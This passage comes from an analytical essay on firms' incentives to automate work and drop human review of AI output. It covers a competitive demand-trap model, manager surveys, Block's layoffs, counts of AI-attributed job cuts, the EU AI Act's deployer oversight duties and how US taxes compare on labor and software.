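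The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent half, the five firms would automate 58% of tasks instead of 63%, which narrows the gap but leaves it far from closed.

The most important assumption is about new work. The model covers one period and includes no new tasks, so η has to represent everything that happens to displaced workers afterwards. If they all found jobs paying as much as before (η = 1), the gap would be zero. If the new jobs paid better, each firm's automation would bring its rivals extra customers and firms would automate too little, so the right policy would be a subsidy. Falk and Tsoukalas expect η to stay below one because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

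Fortune (2026) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz expects new work to appear as it has before, while the economist Anton Korinek argues that the Industrial Revolution will be no guide if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence. Current data can't settle this disagreement. Fortune cited a Stanford finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% in relative terms since late 2022. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, thinks AI may be causing pockets of disruption that don't show up in aggregate figures, while Brookings reviewed the evidence on current effects and judged it inconclusive. Falk and Tsoukalas claim to have found a vulnerability, but they don't claim that the trap has already taken effect, and they say that displacement has not reached the scale at which their effect would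 be easy to detect.

### Appeals to firms, and evidence of pressure

If the model is roughly right, asking individual firms to automate less will achieve little. If one of the five firms holds its automation at 35% while the others stay at 63%, it gives up about 3.90 euros per task, and its four rivals gain about 2 euros each. The sector's average rate falls only to 57%. A manager who understood the model and cared about the whole industry would do more good by lobbying for a tax or a limit that bound every firm.

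An appeal is more likely to succeed when a firm has misjudged its own interests. An insurer that underestimates its AI's error rate may drop a human review that was saving it money, and better information could persuade it to bring the review back.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm automated under competitive pressure. When the payments company Block cut nearly half its workforce in February 2026, for example, it might have feared its rivals or simply wanted higher profits. Executives' explanations don't help much, because blaming competitors is convenient in either case.

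Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for falling profits during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many firms and very capable AI. They suggest starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms. Falling profits alone would be weak evidence, however, because ordinary price competition can also pass the savings from automation on to customers. Researchers would need to show that customers' spending fell because workers lost income. Even that would show only that the demand trap exists, not that rivals had forced any particular firm to automate.

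If competition drives the decision to automate or cut human review, a company should do so soon after a close rival does, and sooner than a similar company whose rivals have not. Monopolies and public bodies, which have less to fear from rivals, should keep more reviewers than firms that face competition and do the same work with the same tools. Firms that keep their reviewers should lose customers or profit margin. If they keep their reviewers for years and lose neither, competition left them more choice than this view implies.

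## The view that firms automate selectively and keep people where they matter

On this view, competition leaves firms room to choose what to automate, and most managers choose sensibly. Tasks differ in how often AI gets them wrong, how much harm an error does, and how easily a person can spot one. A manager who knows the work can automate the tasks where errors are rare or minor and keep people on the rest. Allianz, for example, has a commercial reason to pass uncertain pet insurance claims to a person, because it loses money when it pays bad claims.

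If this view is right, we would expect managers to be more willing to automate simple work than difficult work, and to remove people gradually, as they see results. There is good evidence that managers distinguish between tasks, but weaker evidence that they wait for results.

### An experiment with German managers

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) tested whether managers treat simple and complex work differently. They added an experiment to a quarterly business survey that ZEW, a German economic research institute, mails to chief executives. Managers at 1,435 firms in manufacturing and the information economy (which includes software, media and professional services) responded between June and August 2026.

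Each manager imagined that the firm had a long-term need for extra capacity in entry-level work. Rost and Stephany randomly assigned managers at 730 of the firms to read about standardized, clearly structured tasks, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer questions. Managers at the other 705 read about tasks that required professional judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations.

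The managers then rated how likely their company was to use AI for these tasks instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average rating for standardized tasks was 3.21. Ratings for complex tasks were 0.54 points lower on average, after adjusting for differences between the firms and managers. Ratings were lower for complex tasks in every group that Rost and Stephany examined, including small and large firms and heavy and light users of AI.

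Each manager saw only one version, so none of them could work out that the study was comparing simple work with complex work and adjust their answers to fit. Both versions used the same entry-level label, so the managers were responding to the work itself and not just to the worker's seniority.

Managers also rated how important it would be for a person to critically review the AI's results. Task complexity made much less difference here. Review scored 4.32 out of 5 for standardized tasks and only 0.15 points higher for complex ones, partly because the first score was already close to the top of the scale.

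The answers about review are also less informative because the question didn't mention any cost, and almost anyone will call checking important when it is free. A manager who rated review at 5 might still drop it on learning that it would take two full-time employees.

Rost and Stephany caution that they measured stated choices in a hypothetical scenario, which gave no wages, software costs or job applicants to consider. The scenario also concerned an additional hire, and a manager who would rather recruit a graduate than use AI for complex work might still dismiss existing staff when profits fall. The sample contains about 12% of the firms that ZEW contacted, so the average scores may not represent German firms in general, although randomization protects the comparison between the two groups.

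### Whom do they expect to hire?

Before reading the scenario, managers had said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. The table leaves out firms that said they did not need the type of employee in question.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level employees | Experienced employees |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

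Most managers expected no change in hiring, which fits the selective view. But on balance, they expected to hire fewer experienced people, though the expected reduction was smaller than for beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted an increase, because someone with expertise has to direct AI and judge its output. Managers reported only the direction of change, not its size, so a few firms that hire many more people could outweigh a larger number that each hire slightly fewer.

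Even careful selection could cause problems later, because many beginners learn an occupation by doing standardized tasks. Rost and Stephany ask where firms will find experienced workers if AI does those tasks. A firm can hope to recruit people its competitors have trained, but this won't work if its competitors also rely on hiring people trained elsewhere.

### What firms report having done

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report the best-sampled survey of how AI has affected jobs so far. Working with central banks, they questioned senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of the executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to reduce employment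 by 0.7% over the next three.

A later survey by the consulting firm McKinsey found more change, though still not much. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents whose organizations used AI, 14% said AI had contributed to an overall fall in their workforce over the past year, and two-thirds reported little or no change. McKinsey's sample includes many very large companies, which may explain part of the difference. Large firms in the German survey were also the most likely to expect less hiring.

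Stable headcounts could mean that managers are keeping people where they matter, or that firms have barely started automating and haven't yet had to decide where people matter. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues fits the second explanation, since executives used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week and 89% reported no effect on productivity.

McKinsey's data offer somewhat more direct support. Tinkoff and colleagues classed 6% of respondents as "high performers" because they credited AI with at least 5% of their organization's operating profit and called its value significant. This group was more likely than the rest to have determined how and when a person needs to check a model's output. That suggests that deciding where to keep people goes along with profitable automation, but it doesn't show that one causes the other, since high performers also spent more on AI and redesigned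 more of their work around it.

### From approving outputs to supervising systems

Firms that keep people on a task today may not plan to keep them there for long. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews that three research teams conducted with 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. They worked in fields such as banking, defense, energy and government, and either developed software with generative AI or built it into their products. Nearly all said that a person in the loop was the current default. Many expected to move to "human-on-the-loop", in which people supervise the system without approving each output.

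A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry said that people always need to be in the loop at the start, and that the company can "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows. The consultant had seen engineers give a 5-million-dollar vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In its next trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency cutoff.

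This is the most persuasive form of the selective view, because the company withdraws people only as the evidence supports it. But the interviews suggest that a company may also move from approving each output to supervision because it has too few reviewers, whatever its tests show. Practitioners at software companies said that the work of validating AI output was growing faster than people's capacity to do it.

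Some organizations have limits that don't depend on confidence. One bank's policy requires a person in the loop for every AI system. At a defense company, national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, and the architect interviewed there said this law, not the technology, prevented a move to supervision. The researchers chose the 18 interviewees for their variety and seniority, so the study can show how experienced people reason about review but not how common each approach is.

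### Cuts made in anticipation of AI

A selective manager would wait for AI to do a task well before removing the people who do it, but many executives say they haven't waited. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reported on a survey of executives. According to a newsletter article, *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% of the 1,006 executives surveyed had made low to moderate reductions in headcount in anticipation of AI, and 21% had made large ones. Another 29% were hiring fewer people.

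These figures are hard to reconcile with the central-bank survey, in which over 90% of executives reported no effect on jobs. The results may differ partly because the surveys covered different firms and partly because they worded their questions differently. An executive who cut staff because of what AI might do next year could truthfully say that AI has had no effect yet. The results differ too much to treat the 60% who reported cuts as an estimate for firms in general.

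A firm that cuts staff because it expects AI to improve has to work with the current error rate until it does. If the improvement comes on schedule, the firm will have saved some wages. If it doesn't, the remaining staff must do the work or the firm must hire again, as Klarna and Commonwealth Bank did after replacing customer service staff.

McKinsey's surveys give a reason to doubt such forecasts. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. The 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern. This result also fits the selective view, since many firms evidently held back when AI delivered less than they had hoped. But the share who expect AI to shrink their workforce in the coming year has since risen to 39%.

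If firms were cutting the right jobs, those that made cuts should also be getting more from AI. Angelo (2026) reported on a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, but the reductions did not correlate with higher returns. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) compared AI investments and layoff announcements with company finances and millions of employee reviews. They concluded that layoffs damage employees' attitudes to AI enough to cancel the expected productivity gain. Neither finding is conclusive, because companies already in difficulty are more likely to lay people off, and returns may take longer than a year or two to appear.

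### Block's layoffs

In February 2026 the payments company Block, which owns Square and Cash App, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026). Block was growing and profitable, and its shares rose almost 17% the next day.

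Dorsey later told Fortune (2026) that Block's leaders had asked how many people they would need if they were building the company today with the latest AI tools, and had settled on a cut of 40%. He said they kept some extra staff in case they had made mistakes, "which we did". This method is closer to designing a new company than to checking, task by task, which work AI already does well.

Block may also have had reasons other than AI for the layoffs. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) noted that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Earlier in February, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) had reported a separate round of cuts. Dorsey acknowledged that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic but denied that this fully explained the layoffs.

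Block did well in the months that followed. According to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026), Block rehired about four people in March, including one whose layoff it blamed on a clerical error. In August Dorsey said Block was developing and releasing products faster than before (Adams, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, 2026). Third-quarter gross profit was 22% higher than a year earlier, and adjusted operating income was 92% higher.

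These results count against the prediction that such a deep cut would quickly cripple the company, but they don't show that AI took over the work of 4,000 people. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed the jump in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, which issued 40% more in consumer loans than a year before. Wage savings also show up in the accounts immediately, while damage from weaker checking can take much longer to appear.

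### Counting the jobs lost to AI

The most widely quoted count of AI layoffs in the United States comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm adds up the job cuts employers announce and records the reasons they give. According to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all cuts announced in those months.

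AI's share rose partly because cuts for other reasons fell. Blumenfeld (2026) reported in *Challenger Report* that announced cuts of all kinds dropped by 41%, to 692,510. Cuts for reasons other than AI roughly halved. If they had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 11%.

The count can overstate AI's part because it relies on employers' explanations. Investors may reward a company for describing layoffs as a bet on AI, whereas admitting to weak sales or past over-hiring is embarrassing. Accepting Block's explanation, for example, would mean attributing all 4,000 of its layoffs to AI. Announcements are also only plans, which companies can abandon. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030.

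Rost and Stephany's survey suggests that business conditions may affect what managers say about AI. Among firms with falling revenue that expected the decline to continue, 41.9% said AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. Some of the struggling firms may be blaming AI for cuts they would make anyway, while others may be turning to AI because they need to save money. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

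The count can also understate AI's role. It leaves out firms that stop hiring graduates or don't replace people who leave, because neither involves a layoff. Lower hiring was a common response to AI in both the German survey and Davenport and Srinivasan's. Employers who fear a backlash from staff or customers may also describe AI-related cuts as restructuring.

Employers seem to describe AI's role in layoffs differently depending on whom they are telling. Since 2025, New York has asked companies that file legal notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved. Giella found that no notice cited AI in the first year, while companies nationwide attributed tens of thousands of cuts to it in their announcements. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer Giella interviewed, blamed unclear guidance about what counts as AI involvement and whether companies must answer. From July 2027, California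 will require employers to give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, and its labor department will publish quarterly totals.

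## The view that law must require deployers to keep human oversight

Supporters of a fourth view want the law to require deployers to keep people who can monitor an AI system, overrule it and switch it off, whether or not doing so is profitable. This goes further than requiring employers to disclose AI's part in layoffs.

Supporters of this view place the duty on deployers partly because nobody else can fulfil it, since the deployer controls the training, time and authority that overseers need. The deployer also knows how the tool will be used. One employer might use ranking software to sort 40 job applications that a recruiter will read anyway, while another might use the same software to reject 9,000 applications that nobody will read.

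Another reason is that a bad decision often harms people who aren't the deployer's customers. A policyholder whose claim goes wrong can move to another insurer, but a rejected job applicant has no business to take elsewhere and may never learn that the software misread a career break. The deployer's share of the damage, b in the review rule, is then close to zero.

Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 5% of applicants, a recruiter would catch 60% of those errors, and each error costs the applicant 1,000 euros and the employer 50. These numbers are invented. If reviewing an application costs 5 euros, it saves applicants 30 euros on average but saves the employer only 1.50, so an employer that counts only its own costs won't do it. (The 30 euros overstates the loss to society, because somebody else gets the job. The argument is stronger when many employers buy the same tool and it rejects the same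 people everywhere.)

A duty that binds every firm also weakens the pressure of competition, because no firm can then undercut its rivals by dropping review.

### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts this view into law for some uses of AI. It entered into force in August 2024, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it with effect from July 27, 2026.

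The amendment did not change the Act's two central definitions, provider and deployer, which appear in a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is both. The Act also applies to organizations outside the EU if people use the system's output inside the EU, so a company can't avoid the rules by ranking applicants for a job in Lyon on a server in New York.

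Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the Act classes it as high-risk. A personnel department could do the last of these without noticing. If it has a general-purpose chatbot score job applications, the employer has, on a plain reading, become the provider of a recruitment system. It must then meet a provider's much heavier duties, including technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

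In such cases, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But the provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a term in the chatbot's conditions takes on the provider's duties without its help.

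### Which uses are high-risk

Most of the Act's duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. The others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who gets public benefits.

A system on that list can still avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four conditions, any one of which can exempt a system. The recruitment examples don't come from the Act.

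| Condition in Article 6(3) | Possible example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting applications by language |
| Improves work a person has already finished | Polishing a letter the recruiter wrote |
| Detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Flagging a recruiter whose past scores look inconsistent |
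| Prepares for an assessment | Translating CVs |

None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, which in EU law means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work. Software that scores job applicants almost certainly does this.

The provider decides whether an exemption applies, and must document its reasoning and register the system. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that the provider's stated purpose also largely determines whether the system is on the high-risk list. A cautious deployer therefore starts by checking that its own plans match that stated purpose.

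### What each side must do about oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* page describes the provider's duties. A high-risk system must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

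The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor how the system works, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the national regulator. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

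The two articles require oversight, but they require people to review each output only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. For everything else on the list, oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organize their own staff. An employer could therefore comply by having people handle exceptions or check samples, if the provider's instructions allow that and the risks don't require more.

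### Assessing the effect on people's rights

Some deployers must also assess a system's likely effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It excludes AI used in critical infrastructure. The Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of these public services.

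The assessment describes where, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the national regulator and updates them when circumstances change, but doesn't need the regulator's approval to go ahead. The amendment lets deployers reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessments they already carry out, and the Commission has sought feedback on a draft template for the questionnaire.

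This duty was among the most disputed parts of the Act. The legal scholar Gill-Pedro writes that it was missing from the Commission's original proposal and that Parliament added it. He sees it as an important tool for national governments that want to protect fundamental rights. But the duty doesn't cover most private employers, even when they use AI to decide whom to hire.

### An employer that screens applicants

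Suppose that in 2028 a German retailer with annual sales of 500 million euros receives 10,000 applications for shop jobs. It buys a newly released tool that scores every application and rejects the lowest 70%. The retailer would apply the Act roughly as follows.

1. It checks whether the tool is high-risk. Filtering and evaluating job applicants is on the Annex III list, and scoring them is profiling, so no exemption applies.
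2. It checks its own role. It uses the vendor's product unmodified, for its intended purpose and under the vendor's name, so it is a deployer. If its own staff had built the tool on a general-purpose chatbot, it would probably be the provider too.
3. It reads the instructions. If they call for a recruiter to look at applicants just below the cutoff and at a monthly sample of the rest, the retailer must arrange that. If it supplies examples of successful past applicants, it can't use only head-office staff to represent people who will work in shops.
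4. It appoints overseers. They need training on this tool, time to use it properly, and the authority to rescue an applicant whom the software rejected.
5. It tells people. Applicants must learn that the retailer uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them. If employees can apply for the jobs too, the retailer informs them and their representatives before it starts.
6. It watches the results and keeps the logs. If recruiters notice that the tool marks down foreign diplomas, the retailer may have to stop using it and report the problem. If the tool has led it to break discrimination law, that is a "serious incident", which the retailer must report immediately, first to the vendor and then to the regulator.
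7. It answers questions. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant who believes that the decision harmed their rights can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

The retailer doesn't owe a fundamental rights impact assessment. A city council that bought the same tool to hire gardeners would.

The AI Act would still allow the tool to reject most of those 7,000 people without anyone reading their applications. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

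### Fines and who imposes them

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up. The maximum fine for a small mid-cap with a turnover of 100 million euros therefore fell from 15 million euros to 3 million.

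*Article 99* doesn't list skipping the impact assessment among the breaches that carry this fine. Member states must set their own penalties for unlisted breaches, so a bank that skips the assessment may face different consequences in different countries.

National regulators supervise most deployers, except mainly companies that deploy AI they also provide. If Anthropic screened its own applicants in Europe with a system it had built on Claude, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it and could fine it for breaches that Article 99 doesn't list. A retailer that bought the same system would answer to its national regulator.

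### The 2026 amendment

The deployer duties for Annex III uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the amendment, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them by 16 months.

| Duty | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting staff's AI literacy | February 2, 2025 | In force, in weaker form |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

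Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that duties already in force, such as the bans on certain practices, continued without a break.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 covers all deployers, including those whose systems aren't high-risk. It used to require them to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI know enough about it. They must now take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council explained that strict obligations didn't suit every organization and burdened small firms in particular. A deployer could probably meet the new duty by offering a decent course, even if some employees learn little from it. The separate requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent and trained did not change.

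The amendment also took AI in machinery out of the Act's direct control. The Commission must write requirements for it into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. They must reflect several of the Act's articles, mostly about design and documentation, but not Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. A factory that runs a machine with a high-risk AI component may therefore never have to meet those duties.

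A larger gap is that the high-risk rules won't apply to a system put on the market or into service before the relevant start date, unless its design later changes significantly. One earlier sale exempts the whole model, so a vendor that sells a screening tool to a single employer in November 2027 can still sell the identical tool in 2029, and its customers then apparently owe none of the Article 26 duties. Older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

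How much the exemption matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Vendors update AI products constantly, and replacing the underlying model might well qualify. The Parliament and Council justified the exemption partly as a way to give providers enough time. That reason makes more sense for a vendor that would have to redesign its product than for an employer, which can assign a trained person to an old tool as easily as to a new one.

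### What the Act leaves to the deployer

The AI Act does not stop a deployer from abolishing a role. The retailer could dismiss most of its recruiters if it kept enough capable people to oversee the tool. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers who will be subject to a high-risk system, but it does not give them a veto. A recruiter whose job disappears because software now reads the applications is also not obviously "subject" to that software. The Act therefore gives such workers little protection, though national labor law may give them more.

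Most of the work that organizations automate is not high-risk. The Annex III entry for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so Allianz's automated pet and food-spoilage claims appear to fall outside it. Meta's reviews of new product features and most programming and customer service also appear to fall outside Annex III. In these areas a deployer can remove every reviewer without breaching Article 26. It may still have to follow the Act's transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026 and help people recognize when they are dealing with AI. The Commission published guidelines on those rules in July, as Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*.

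### Cost, vagueness and delay

Critics of the Act complain first about its cost, and the EU's legislators partly agree. In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, they concede that compliance has been more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national regulators were late. The recitals give no figures, so it's hard to judge how large the burden is or how much of it falls on deployers.

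A duty isn't mistaken just because it costs money. In the hiring example, a review that costs 5 euros saves applicants 30 euros. But a law that required a person to review everything would sometimes waste money, as at the hypothetical claims desk with the better model. The Act avoids this by requiring oversight in proportion to the risk.

That flexibility leads to the complaint that the duties are vague. The Act doesn't specify how many cases one overseer may handle, or how long a person should spend on each. A company could appoint someone with the right certificate, give them 15 seconds per application, and argue that it had provided competent oversight. (Whether people in that position catch errors is a separate question, and a law can't settle it by requiring them to be there.)

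Vagueness also makes the fines a weaker deterrent. The retailer saves 3.50 euros per application, or 35,000 euros a year, by skipping review. A 1% annual chance of a 3.5-million-euro fine would cancel that saving, so regulators wouldn't need to catch many offenders. But they would have to show that the retailer's arrangements broke the law, and a company that doubts they can will take the threat less seriously.

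Defenders can reply that guidance will narrow the range of excuses, and that any fixed number of minutes would be wrong for most uses. But the guidance has been slow to arrive. The Commission's deadline for explaining which systems are high-risk was February 2, 2026. It published a draft in May and took comments until July 23. The draft covers only classification and leaves compliance duties for later, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. The amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, but sets no date for them. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline*, but it covers providers' duties under Article 14.

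The delay itself is harder to defend. The legislators reasoned that enforcing the duties without standards or regulators would have raised costs unjustifiably. That argument is persuasive when applied to providers, who need standards to guide the design of their systems. Deployers depend on providers' instructions for some of their duties, but an employer doesn't need a European standard to tell applicants that software is scoring them, or to give a recruiter the authority to overrule it.

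December 2027 is nearly three and a half years after the Act's adoption, and automation can move much faster than that, as Claude's growing role in Anthropic's own research shows. The postponement also weakly supports Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that governments will have trouble restraining automation because they compete with one another. The support is weak because the official reasons for the new dates were late standards and costs, not foreign rivals.

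Article 2 allows member states that want to act sooner to keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does. It also allows them to let unions and employers agree on such terms themselves. A country could, for example, require consultation before an employer hands a function to AI, or limit how many cases one overseer handles.

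## Do tax rules and cost accounting make automation look cheaper than it is?

An employer pays payroll tax on the wages of a person who oversees its AI, but not on the AI itself. The tax system therefore makes human work, including human review, more expensive relative to software.

The MIT Stone Center's figures for the United States, 25.5% on labor and 5% on software and equipment, come from an older paper. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, measured the gap between what an employer pays for a worker and what the worker gets. They counted:

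- a payroll tax of 15.3%, including both the employer's and the employee's halves
- an average income tax of about 10%, for people below the top 5% of earners
- 35 cents of every dollar employers spend on benefits, because research suggests workers value that dollar at only about 65 cents

Some people also lose welfare or disability payments when they take a job. Treating that loss as a tax raises the rate on labor to 33.5%.

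"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" measures the effective tax on software and equipment by comparing what an investment earns before tax with what investors keep. If software must earn 5% a year to leave its investors with 4%, the effective tax is 20%. The calculation includes corporate and personal income taxes, as well as deductions for the purchase and for interest on any borrowing. The effective tax rate fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and then to 5% after a 2017 law let companies deduct the full price of such purchases immediately.

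That allowance was temporary and had begun to shrink when Congress restored it in July 2025. It is now permanent for property acquired after January 19, 2025 (EY, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) describes the new law as largely extending or restoring the 2017 rules, so the 5% figure is probably still about right.

European countries also tax labor more heavily than capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) puts the average EU rate at 37% on labor and 19.6% on capital. The gap ranges from 7 percentage points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 in Slovakia. The EU capital rate covers all kinds of capital, including property, so it is not directly comparable with the American rate of 5%.

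### Rented AI and purchased software

A company that rents its AI deducts the subscription as it pays for it, just as it deducts wages. Arguments about tax and automation often focus on write-offs, which don't directly help such a company.

Suppose a claims clerk earns $60,000 plus benefits that cost the employer $12,000, while an AI subscription that could do the same work costs $72,000. The dollar amounts are invented, but the tax rates are current federal ones.

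| | Employee | AI subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits, or subscription | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax (7.65% of salary) | $4,590 | $0 |
| Cost before corporate tax | $76,590 | $72,000 |
| Corporate tax saved by the deduction (21%) | $16,084 | $15,120 |
| Cost after corporate tax | $60,506 | $56,880 |

The deduction reduces both costs by 21%, so it doesn't affect which is cheaper. The employer's half of the payroll tax raises the clerk's cost by 6.4%. The clerk also pays $4,590 in payroll tax and, at the 10% average rate, $6,000 in income tax. These taxes affect the employer only through the salary it must offer to attract someone. If we include them and value the benefits at 65 cents on the dollar, the clerk gets $57,210 from a job that costs the employer $76,590, a gap of 25%, which is close to the average that Acemoglu and colleagues found.

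When the employer buys software instead, write-offs and borrowing also matter. Suppose the software costs $216,000 and lasts three years. An immediate write-off cuts the employer's tax by $45,360 in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over three years would save the same total, but later. At an interest rate of 5%, getting the money sooner is worth about $2,100, or 1% of the software's price.

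Within the corporate tax, an immediate write-off treats purchased software the same as wages, because the employer can deduct either as soon as it pays. A slower write-off would make software more expensive, which would offset some of the payroll tax on labor.

Borrowing can save the employer more. If it borrows the full price at 6% and repays a third each year, deducting the interest saves it about $5,400 over the three years. It could also deduct interest on money borrowed to pay wages, but it pays wages as the work is done and rarely needs to borrow three years of wages in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* describes the tax system as heavily favoring investments financed with debt. The 2025 law permanently loosened a limit on interest deductions, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Key Tax Changes for Businesses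 from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Across all companies, though, the effect of borrowing seems modest. Acemoglu and colleagues' rate for the 2010s rose only from 10% to 12% when they assumed that companies didn't borrow.

A company that rents AI may benefit from these rules indirectly, because data center owners get the deductions and may pass on some of the savings in lower prices.

### How a small tax gap can tip the decision

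Self-checkout machines are a common example of so-so automation, since they reduce the need for cashiers without making anyone much more productive. (The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, objects that this ignores the useful work the cashiers can do instead.)

Suppose the AI subscription costs $75,000 rather than $72,000. Replacing the clerk then saves the employer $1,590 a year before corporate tax. Without the employer's payroll tax, the clerk would cost $72,000, and the employer would lose $3,000 a year by automating. The employer automates only because payroll tax applies to the clerk's wages and not to the software. Until the clerk finds similar work, the government also loses $15,180 a year in payroll and income taxes, less whatever the AI company pays on its extra income.

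With or without a payroll tax, the employer would replace the clerk if the subscription cost $30,000 and keep the clerk if it cost $100,000. Taxes change the decision only when the clerk and the subscription cost about the same, which is also when automation brings the smallest gain.

The payroll tax makes human review more expensive too, but removing it wouldn't always make the review worth keeping. At the hypothetical claims desk, a review cost 4 euros and saved the insurer 3. Without a payroll tax like the employer's half of the American one, the review would cost about 3.75 euros, so the insurer would still drop it.

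### Estimates of excess automation

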